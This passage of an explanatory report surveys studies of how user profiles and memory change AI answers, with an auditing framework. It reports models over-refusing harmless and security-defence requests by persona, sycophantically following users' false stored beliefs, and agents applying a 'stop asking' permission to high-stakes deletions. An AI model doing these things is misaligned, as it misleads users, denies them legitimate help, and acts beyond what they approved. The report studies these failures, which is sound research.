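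Here the model with Ana's profile is one judge, the model with Ben's is another, and the questions are the cases. Level noise would mean that Ana gets "yes" more often than Ben across all questions. Pattern noise would mean that the gap between them depends on the question. Occasion noise is the variation between reruns, W.

Suppose Ana's chance of "yes" is 0.9 for a question about carrying over vacation and 0.5 for one about buying a desk chair, while Ben's chances are 0.5 and 0.9. Both average 0.7, so a comparison of their averages would find nothing. But D is 0.16 for each question. If g is the gap between two users' chances on a question, then across all questions

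average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

The left side is the divergence between the two users. The squared average gap is level noise, and the variance of the gap is pattern noise. An auditor should therefore calculate D for each question before averaging.

Pattern noise is easy to overlook. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave models with different personas situational judgment tests, which ask what someone should do in a described scenario. The persona accounted for only 3.75% of the variation in responses and the scenario for about 39%. The remaining 57% combined random variation with any pattern noise, meaning effects that a persona had in some scenarios but not others. The 3.75% mostly reflects level noise, so it is a lower limit on the persona's influence, as the paper cautions.

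Only repeated runs can separate personalization from random variation. Statisticians do this with generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to ratings by language models. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applies it to people who answered the same survey questions more than once. The second round of answers made it possible to tell that 61.2% of the variation in how individuals departed from a question's average answer was stable and the rest was noise.

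But reruns cannot replace a varied group of users. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini simulated survey respondents, and its repeated answers for one persona varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people who fitted the same description. An auditor who runs one invented "sales manager" 50 times learns how much the model's answers vary at random, but little about how sales managers' profiles differ.

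The Feynman experiment shows that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, even at temperature zero. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as free of noise, since the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but this is true of a fixed scoring formula and not always of a language model.

### What each metric misses

All of these calculations depend on a rule for deciding when two answers disagree. For a yes-or-no question the rule is simple. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out, however, that forced choices cannot reveal differences that appear only in open-ended answers, which are how most people use these models. For longer answers, auditors have several options:

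| Metric | What it compares | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The characters or words | Treats "20 weeks" and "twenty weeks" as different |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | The separate facts in each answer | Misses tone, emphasis and any fact not on its list |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of the overall meaning | May barely register a change from 20 weeks to 16, but reacts to style |
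| Named-entity overlap | The people, places and organizations mentioned | Misses a reversal such as "Lisbon gets more than head office" |
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions specify | Can be inconsistent or influenced by wording |

Exact match would count 80 different answers in the Feynman experiment, even though the first difference, between Queens and New York City, was not a contradiction. Measures of word overlap are less strict but have a similar weakness. Rauba and colleagues found them highly sensitive to small changes and instead used the cosine similarity of embeddings. For two embeddings u and v, this is

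cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It handles paraphrases well, but Rauba and colleagues also found that effect sizes and p-values depended on which embedding model they used. They assume that the embedding reflects similarity as people judge it. That is doubtful for workplace policy, where a single digit may be the only part of the answer that matters.

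Comparing answers claim by claim comes closest to showing what an employer needs to know. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of twelve personas, with five runs of each combination. They used software to check every answer for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription medication, by searching for particular terms. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it cannot reliably distinguish recommending a drug from warning against it. Two answers can also contain the same number of facts but different ones, so the individual items matter more than the total. The researchers consider it essential to have people read and score the content as well.

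An LLM judge can read for content, but it introduces its own errors. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next, so with a pass mark of 5 the passage would have passed the first night and failed the second. Claude Sonnet 5's scores were far more repeatable, but largely because it kept giving zeros.

Wording can also affect judges' verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) made surface changes, such as adding informal language, to texts that judges had already assessed. Informal language changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, and each type of change on its own altered about 2% of a GPT model's. Using several judges may help less than it seems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with a human's preference in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were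 independent. But each comparison had only one human vote, so some of these shared disagreements may reflect odd choices by the human rather than errors by the judges.

Subtracting the noise floor does not remove these problems. A judge that makes random mistakes pulls both B and W toward 50%, which shrinks the difference between them and hides some of the divergence. In the vacation example, if the judge reversed 10% of its same-or-different verdicts at random, W would rise from 26% to about 31%, B would fall from 55% to 54%, and D would shrink from 29 points to 23. Systematic mistakes can also make style differences look like differences in substance. If Ben's custom instructions ask for informal language, all his answers will be informal and Ana's won't, so a judge or embedding that reacts to informality will raise B and leave W almost unchanged, however many times the auditor repeats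 the runs. For invariant questions about policy, an auditor should therefore rely on a list of the required facts and have people check a sample of the answers.

### ConsistencyAI

The largest test of this kind among the studies here has several of these weaknesses. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including climate change, gun control and housing costs. They repeated each request with 100 personas, for 37,500 queries in total. The personas came from a synthetic dataset that NVIDIA built to match US demographics. Each prompt began with the persona's age, sex, home town, job, education, personality and cultural background.

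The researchers converted the answers into embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity between answers given to different personas. Scores ranged from 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for xAI's Grok-4, with a mean of 0.86. Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent. By topic, the US trade deficit had the highest average, 0.92, and housing costs the lowest, 0.82. The researchers suggest this is because trade figures come from standardized official reports, whereas housing data vary by region and source.

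These scores alone don't measure how much a model personalizes, because they combine the persona's effect with random variation. To separate the two, the researchers had each model answer one question for one persona 100 times as a control. Of the 25 models, 20 were less consistent across personas than in the control when measured by embedding similarity, but only 14 were when measured by named-entity overlap.

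If personas had no effect and each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 20 or more out of 25 would occur about once in 500 trials, and 14 or more about a third of the time. These odds are only a rough guide because the models are not fully independent. Several come from the same developers, and all faced the same control question. Still, the evidence that personas changed the overall text is much stronger than the evidence that they changed which organizations and people it mentioned. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the models mainly shifted emphasis and kept a stable core of entities.

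The control is too narrow to support much more than that. It covered only one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, and the paper does not specify whether the researchers compared the control with the same topic in the main experiment or with all 15 topics. That topic averaged 0.872 in the main experiment, above the overall mean of 0.856, so if the comparison used all 15, some models may have looked more consistent in the control only because the question was easier to answer consistently.

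Using a single persona is also risky, because noise floors differ between personas. Jack and colleagues found that some personas produced much more stable recommendations than others. A better control would rerun many personas on every topic, though 100 runs of each combination would require 3.75 million queries. Five runs of each would be enough to estimate a noise floor for each topic by pooling the personas.

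The embeddings also reflected differences in style. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers, with analogies such as showing a library card. Those answers formed a separate cluster, although explaining something simply to a child need not change the facts. Qwen3-Max's answers also formed two groups. One opened with border enforcement and went to users who were 39 years old on average, while the other opened with geography and went to users who were 21 on average. This difference in emphasis could matter more than a difference in style. But without reruns on this topic, nobody can tell how often the same user would have received both openings.

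Errors and refusals also affected some results. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score for any topic, 0.49 on the causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but it also returned 48 errors on that topic. Claude 3.5 declined to give facts 58 times, mainly to children. An auditor should count errors and refusals separately, because neither shows that two people received different facts.

### Consistent but wrong

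Banyas and colleagues argue, correctly, that selecting different true facts for different people can also mislead. But they did not check whether the facts were true, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy. Sibony and Sunstein call shared error bias, as opposed to noise, and compare it to five shots that land close together, below and to the left of the target.

In the vacation example, D is 29 points. If the correct answer is "yes", the four colleagues get it 60% of the time on average. If everyone had Tom's profile, D would fall to zero, but they would get the correct answer only 10% of the time. A model that always answered "no" would always be wrong, but an auditor who had only the consistency scores would rank it first because it would have no divergence or noise.

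When the correct answer to a question depends on the user's role, a D of zero can be a sign of error. It would be one if the model told Ana, Marta and Tom on every run that they get "20 weeks" of parental leave.

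## Different facts for different people

When a profile changes the answer to an invariant question, at least one person gets a wrong or incomplete answer. This can happen in four main ways. The model may repeat a false belief stored in the profile, say it doesn't know something it would tell another user, treat the question as irrelevant to the person asking, or simplify the answer until it is wrong. The first requires a mistake in the profile, but a true and harmless sentence about someone's job can cause the other three.

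### Personas unrelated to the question

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar and colleagues put a short description of the asker, or persona, before each factual question. A matching persona described someone likely to ask that question, and they drew unrelated personas at random from a public collection. One question was where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of biological rhythm research, studied medicine. The matching persona was a trainee in that research field, and the unrelated one was an aspiring shipbroker.

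The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the oldest model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and for one of the strongest, DeepSeek-R1.

| Question set | Claude 3 Sonnet: no persona | Matching | Unrelated | DeepSeek-R1: no persona | Matching | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research; yes, no or maybe) | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |
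| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 31.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 60.4 |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

Claude 3 Sonnet lost 55% of its accuracy on PubMedQA when it was given an unrelated persona. Its score fell to 18%, while guessing at random among yes, no and maybe would score about 33%, so the model was probably often giving no answer at all. The other five models lost 3–9 points on the same questions, and all six declines were statistically significant. On TriviaQA, only Claude 3 Sonnet's decline was significant. The models lost accuracy even though the researchers had instructed them to answer objectively.

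All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what employees now use.

For colleagues, the gap between two personas matters more than the gap between a persona and no persona. If a biomedical researcher and a shipbroker had both asked the PubMedQA questions, the researcher would have received correct answers about 30 percentage points more often than the shipbroker with Claude 3 Sonnet and 6 points more often with DeepSeek-R1.

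To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 2,000 cases in which a model answered correctly either without a persona or with an unrelated one, but not both. The model replied that it lacked the knowledge in 868 cases, commented on the mismatch between the topic and the persona in 565, and declined to answer in 206 because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. For example, when a Colombian swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied only that the question had nothing to do with swimming.

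In another 229 cases, the model withheld an answer because of what it inferred about the user's purpose. In 65, it refused a harmless question on ethical grounds. When a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's persona. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe, the model answered as an orthodontist who knew only about dentistry.

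These categories overlap, and they show how answers failed but not how often, because the researchers picked only cases where correctness had changed. Some of those answers would probably have changed on a rerun anyway. Still, many of the failures were missing answers rather than false ones, so an auditor who looks only for contradictions between colleagues' answers would overlook them.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied the persona's reading level for three Claude models. On GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.8% for advanced readers and 48.5% for beginners. In their tests, models often gave weaker readers wrong answers or directed them to simpler material. But beginning readers are unlikely to ask graduate-level physics questions.

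The same model was much more sensitive to the persona's attitude toward evidence. On SimpleQA, its accuracy barely changed with an unrelated persona, but fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for skeptical users and 14.5% for credulous ones. The model might have a reason to hold back with a user who accepts only primary sources, but that doesn't explain the drop for users who believe everything.

### Newer models and stated preferences

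A test with newer models found smaller losses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, described a user by ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. They then asked benchmark questions on arithmetic, common sense and academic subjects. Adding the profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

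The profile had much more effect on how some answers read. An answer can contain the right fact and still mention Ben's age and stress levels unnecessarily. An LLM judge scored answers to a separate set of questions that needed no personal information, from 0 for answers full of irrelevant personal details to 100 for answers with none. With the profile, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 100 to 12, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell only to 97.

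Personalization harmed advice more than factual accuracy. When users asked open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to them if it didn't have their profile, but only 34% if it did. The options it left out varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Wang and colleagues sampled each personalized response 20 times, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

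A user's preferences about answers can also affect whether a model gets the facts right. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) added preferences, such as a liking for concise answers, to multiple-choice questions. The breakage rate is the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong when a preference was added. It was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

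On questions that require several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could make a model leave out necessary steps. But on TruthfulQA, a set of mostly short questions about common misconceptions, preferences for context or practical examples caused more errors than preferences for clear, concise answers. Okite and colleagues suspect that the models overthought these questions.

### Education, fluency and dialect

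Earlier research looked at users' education and background. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting short user biographies before questions. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On science exam questions, Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline was not statistically significant.

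Claude also declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The models tested are also more than two years old.

Employees seldom tell a model how educated they are, but their writing may suggest it. If two colleagues phrase a question differently, their questions, q, differ even when their profiles, P, are identical, so turning off memory would not remove differences caused by phrasing. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models in Singaporean and African American English on questions they had answered correctly in standard American English. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 7–20 points. Small models such as Gemma-2B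 generally lost the most.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found nearly the opposite with two small open models. When a user wrote "I'm Black", the models refused more often and gave answers less like the Wikipedia reference text. When the user instead wrote in African American English, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the reference than with standard English.

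The two results may be compatible. Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction before the task, so the subject matter stayed in standard English, whereas the other study put the questions into dialect. Similarity to a Wikipedia sentence is also a weaker measure than correctness.

Users' fluency seems to have a modest effect on the quality of responses to writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models English requests of varying quality. For each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, response quality rose by 0.04–0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models mostly did not reproduce users' spelling mistakes, but weak organization and vocabulary did carry over into the responses. An employee who drafts a report in a second language may therefore get a somewhat weaker text than a fluent colleague would.

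### False and outdated memories

The personal details discussed so far were true, or at least irrelevant. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang and colleagues examined memories that point to a wrong answer. They call the resulting error memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or preference that the user did not mention in the question overrides the evidence.

In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered objective questions with and without access to a user's mistaken memory. One user, for instance, remembered learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The mistaken memories cut the model's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers that agreed with the mistake from 24.3% to 52.3%, an increase of 28 percentage points.

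The full benchmark places such memories in long conversations and has five tasks. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy in percent, first with the whole conversation in the prompt and then with seven memory systems that store and retrieve parts of it.

| Task | What the model should do | Whole conversation | Seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective fact judgment | Not treat a memory as evidence | 61.7 | 56.3–63.4 |
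| Contextual scope control | Not apply a preference where it doesn't belong | 79.0 | 28.0–83.0 |
| Memory-evidence conflict | Follow verified evidence over a memory | 59.7 | 0.7–84.3 |
| Valid memory selection | Use the current preference, not an old one | 77.7 | 51.4–78.3 |
| Personalized memory use | Use a valid preference to improve advice | 60.3 | 35.0–58.3 |

Without memory, the model scored 74.3% on objective facts, and every memory system lowered that score by at least 11 points. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%.

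Some errors in the benchmark have causes other than sycophancy. On contextual scope control, the memory system Mem0 reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 79% to 28%, but the share of answers that wrongly followed a memory rose only from 17% to 21%. Most of the additional errors must have another cause, perhaps that Mem0 had not kept the details needed to answer.

Poor retrieval can also cause sycophancy. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user has a favorite laptop, but another laptop has better specifications. If a memory system retrieves the preference without the specifications, the language model can't weigh one against the other. When Qwen3-8B used the LightMem memory system, this happened in 89% of the conflict cases, and Qwen3-8B got all of those wrong.

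Retrieving both the evidence and the conflicting memory did not guarantee a good answer either. Another memory system, A-Mem, always gave Qwen3-8B both, but the model answered only 26% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83% with A-Mem, so accuracy depends heavily on the language model.

Outdated memories cause a similar problem. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B answered 53% of questions correctly when it had only the user's updated preference, but 26% when it also had the old one. If Ana's profile names both Roberto Moreno and his successor as the reviewer for Project Walby, the model may still send her to Moreno.

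A user's history can mislead a model even when it contains no mistaken beliefs. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) study what they call personalization-induced hallucination, where a model answers a question correctly without a user's history but incorrectly with it. They paired factual questions with histories on similar subjects that did not contain the answers. Three small open models got 9–40% of the questions right, depending on the model and the method of personalization. When the researchers removed the history's influence from the models' internal activity in cases where it risked misleading them, accuracy rose to between 75% and 86% in 11 of 12 comparisons.

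These low scores are weak evidence of how the models perform in normal use. The researchers selected questions that were likely to cause confusion. Their prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history, which did not contain the answer, so a model that followed the instruction closely was bound to fail.

Sun and colleagues also had small models play students and learn facts from larger models. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had a user's history. But the ordinary teachers had instructions to explain things in detail, step by step, while the personalized teachers had instructions to be concise, so the history may not explain the whole difference.

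### What memory extraction leaves out

Extracting memories from a user's conversations can add errors. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with a benchmark named MIST. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception to an AI assistant. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or the statements that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation.

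Their main measure covers questions that the model answers correctly with no context. It is the percentage of those for which the model switches to the wrong answer that the misconception suggests. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question, asked again | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
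| MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

The first row is the noise floor. On science and medicine, the full conversation had no measurable effect, and the memory systems added only one or two points. When GPT-5.2 was simply asked the same science questions again, 2.2% of its correct answers became wrong. The 5% breakage rate that Okite and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 may therefore be partly due to chance.

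The moral questions were not strictly factual, because the model had to judge actions in everyday situations, but people largely agree on the answers. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's accuracy on them fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, not much better than guessing between two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse with Mem0, following the user's misconception in 40.2% of cases, compared with 1.6% when it had the full conversation.

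Extraction adds errors mainly because it keeps what the user said and drops the assistant's correction. Suppose Ben says that rounding up expense claims is fine because everyone does it, and the model explains why it isn't. The stored memory may contain only Ben's opinion, so when he later asks about a colleague's expenses, the model receives that opinion without the earlier correction.

Several experiments support this explanation. When the assistant criticized the user's misconception instead of supporting it, errors on moral questions hardly changed with Mem0 (43.7% and 42.1%). With Zep, which seems to retain more of the assistant's side, they fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When users accepted the criticism, Mem0's error rate dropped to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also changed the input so that Mem0 treated the assistant's messages as the user's, and errors fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Summaries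 of both sides of the conversation reduced errors to 12.8%, even though they were about as short as the extracted memories, so shortening alone doesn't explain the errors.

Models also appear to give a statement more weight when the prompt labels it as a memory. In another experiment, presenting extracted memories as ordinary chat reduced the error rate on moral questions from 31.2% to 20.0%. Presenting the full conversation as memory raised the error rate from 12.6%, with a minimal prompt, to 21.4%.

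*MemSyco-Bench* seems to contradict this, because on objective facts, giving the model the full conversation did about as much harm as using the memory systems. The results may differ because the assistant in MIST often challenges the misconception, so the full conversation includes a correction. When the assistant supported the misconception, errors with the full conversation rose from 6.1% to 15.5%. The full conversation probably protects users only if it includes a correction.

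Memories can also correct a model. When the model was initially wrong and the user's stored view was right, memory systems led the model to the correct moral answer in 72–87% of cases. An employee who knows the subject well may therefore get better answers than a colleague who doesn't.

### Real colleagues' profiles

Colleagues usually have more in common than the personas in these tests. ConsistencyAI's personas included children, and *Who's Asking?* chose personas at random from a pool that included a safecracker. Ana and Ben are both adults with professional jobs, and both would count as matching personas for most questions about their own work. For them, the effect of job title or education is probably closer to the few points that newer models lost than to Claude 3 Sonnet's large drop on PubMedQA. The effect could be larger when someone asks about an unfamiliar field, or in an organization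 that employs both research scientists and warehouse staff.

A single mistaken remark can be enough to create a false memory, so colleagues with similar jobs are still at risk. None of these studies measured how often a real employee's question is about the subject of a false memory. Suppose one question in 20 is, and that accuracy on those questions falls by 16 points, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the pilot test. The overall accuracy of the answers Ben gets would fall by only 0.8 points, which would be hard to notice. But every time he asked about that subject, he would face the same increased risk of a wrong answer, while Ana would not.

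Company facts may be more vulnerable than the facts in these tests. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined 31 models whose prompts contradicted what they had learned in training. Models tended to keep their learned answers more often when they were larger and when the subject was common, though this varied considerably between model families. A company's internal vacation rules are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the model has to rely on the prompt. If the system retrieves the official policy, the model can weigh it against Ben's mistaken memory. If the search finds nothing, Ben's mistake may be the only information the model has about the rules.

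## Different refusals and safety advice

A profile can also change how cautious the model is. The model may help one colleague and refuse another. Or it may help both but give them different warnings, or different advice about when to stop and call someone.

Suppose a lab technician and an accountant both ask how to clean up half a litre of spilled acetone, a flammable solvent. If the model gives the technician instructions but only tells the accountant to call the facilities team, it has refused the accountant. If it gives both of them instructions but warns only the accountant to switch off the heater, the answers differ in their safety advice. The model might also explain how a piece of malware survives a restart when a security analyst asks, but not when a sales manager asks the same question.

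Some of these differences are legitimate. If company policy allows only trained staff to clean up solvents, training belongs on the list of facts that may change the answer. The missing warning is harder to justify. The fire risk from acetone vapor is the same for a technician, so leaving the warning out is safe only if she already knows about the risk, and a job title in a profile is weak evidence that she does.

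### Refusals when only the user changes

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), an early study of refusals, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The model refused 76% of conservative political requests when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. For liberal requests, the rates were 40% for liberal users and 68% for conservative users. The model also refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often when the user was a woman, and five percentage points more often for football fans who supported the Los Angeles Chargers than for those who supported the Philadelphia Eagles.

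These rates overstate how often users would meet a refusal, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others. They also compared separate sets of biographies describing the same ethnic group. Refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between these sets, so the gap between men and women may partly reflect the particular biographies. The political result is more reliable, because refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between the sets. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but newer models also react to irrelevant personal details.

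*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each of the 176 tasks had a harmful and a harmless version. Before each task, the user said nothing about themselves, described an ordinary job and hobbies, or gave the same description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows refusal rates for some of the models, as a percentage of tasks.

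| Tasks | Model | No description | Job and hobbies | Job, hobbies and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Harmless | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| Harmless | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| Harmful | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Harmful | GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 59.1 |
| Harmful | DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 61.9 |

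The harmless tasks are the most relevant to colleagues, who rarely give an AI model criminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 49 of them without a description of the user, 67 when the description was of a project coordinator who liked movies and travel, and 81 when it also mentioned a mental health condition. The additional effect of mentioning the condition was not consistently significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. Yildirim doesn't attribute the refusals to stigma, since the sentence about mental health might also have triggered a safety filter or distracted the model from the task.

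Memory can also have the opposite effect. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful questions from existing safety tests, with and without memories of a user's everyday conversations. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of the questions without memories and 24.5–29.3% with them, depending on which of five memory systems supplied the memories. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9% to 21–31%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory that processed a stream of emails committed more safety violations than an agent without memory that read the same emails.

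DeepSeek 3.2 became more cautious in Yildirim's test and less cautious in Guo and colleagues', so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The content of the profile may explain them. Yildirim's description was unrelated to the tasks, whereas a memory system retrieves memories related to the question. When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, unsafe answers increased mainly for questions related to that theme. They argue that a related memory makes a harmful question look innocent. The tests also differed in that models carried out tasks in Yildirim's and answered questions in Guo and colleagues'.

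*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models respond to what they infer about a user's purpose. It presents a trained method for finding and altering the part of a model's internal activity that represents the user. In tests on small open models, changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request.

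Stating a role may not help the security analyst. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. Vague or deflecting answers counted as refusals.

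The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorized, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. The gap was still about eight points between versions of the same requests with and without the statement, so it didn't arise only because authorized students asked about more sensitive things. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with attempts at deception. They tested statements in the request itself, so a role stored in a profile might have a different effect.

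Some evidence suggests that personas matter less than these studies imply. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models on harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, while varying the persona's gender, race, religion or disability. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. But refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for the first 7B version to 13% for the later 9B one.

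The models in these tests had to predict a persona's judgment rather than answer a request from that persona, so the results apply only indirectly to profiles. They still matter to an employer whose staff use different models, because the choice of model could explain a difference in refusals better than their profiles.

### Warnings that memory removes

Counting refusals misses cases where the model helps but leaves out a warning. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests for this with questions whose danger is apparent only from a stored fact. For example, a user might ask about running an engine in the garage when the model's memory says the garage is attached to the house. For each question, the researchers listed two or three critical items that an answer must include and some accurate but optional ones. They then changed only the memory, for example by adding "Prefers short, simple answers",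 and counted how often the model dropped a critical item without telling the user. The stored preference caused models to drop critical safety information.

Permission to skip a check can similarly spread to other tasks. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), AI agents did minor coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then supplied such notes in 300 high-stakes scenarios where the agent should have asked the user or checked something first, and the agents applied the permission too broadly. If Ben tells his model to stop asking before it deletes old drafts, it might later delete a shared folder without asking, while Ana's model would still check with her.

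### Evidence that safe answers depend on the user

The studies so far mostly treat differences between users as errors, but other researchers argue that giving everyone the same answer is unsafe. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An LLM judge then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, with and without the profile.

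When the judge had no user profile, it rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the ratings were 5–6. These results show that an answer's risk varies with the user, but they don't show that a model would give safer answers if it had more information about the user.

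A second experiment tested that by adding up to five facts about the user to the question. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings the judge gave when it didn't see the profile. Adding the facts professionals considered most relevant made little difference compared with adding the ones users said they would most likely mention. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The judge might also have lowered its ratings just because the profile described someone in difficulty.

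In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit. They gave six models questions about health, relationships, money and other sensitive subjects, with or without ten details about the user, such as age, profession and emotional state. The details raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But this score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. A model given no details about the user can hardly do well on fit, so some of the improvement follows from how the score is defined.

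Models often fail to use such details when deciding whether to refuse. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired 157 medical conditions and criminal records with requests that would be harmless from most people. For example, a pregnant user wants to buy alcohol. On average, 18 models refused 18.6% of these requests and 18.4% of similar requests from users with no such condition or record, so the profile made almost no difference on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished more between the two sets, refusing 63.8% of the first and 30.5% of the second. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

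### Does the answer have to vary?

The argument for varying safety answers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.
2. The model knows enough about the person asking to tell which is the case.
3. Therefore, the model should give different people different answers.

The same action can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. A drug that is safe for most adults can harm someone who is pregnant, and *PSG-Agent* (2025) lists profession and risk tolerance as other characteristics that can matter. The danger can also be legal. *MoMHa* (2026) gives the example of prosecutors, whom many countries bar from political activities open to other citizens. Employers have similar rules, such as a ban on trading the company's shares that applies only to staff who see its results early.

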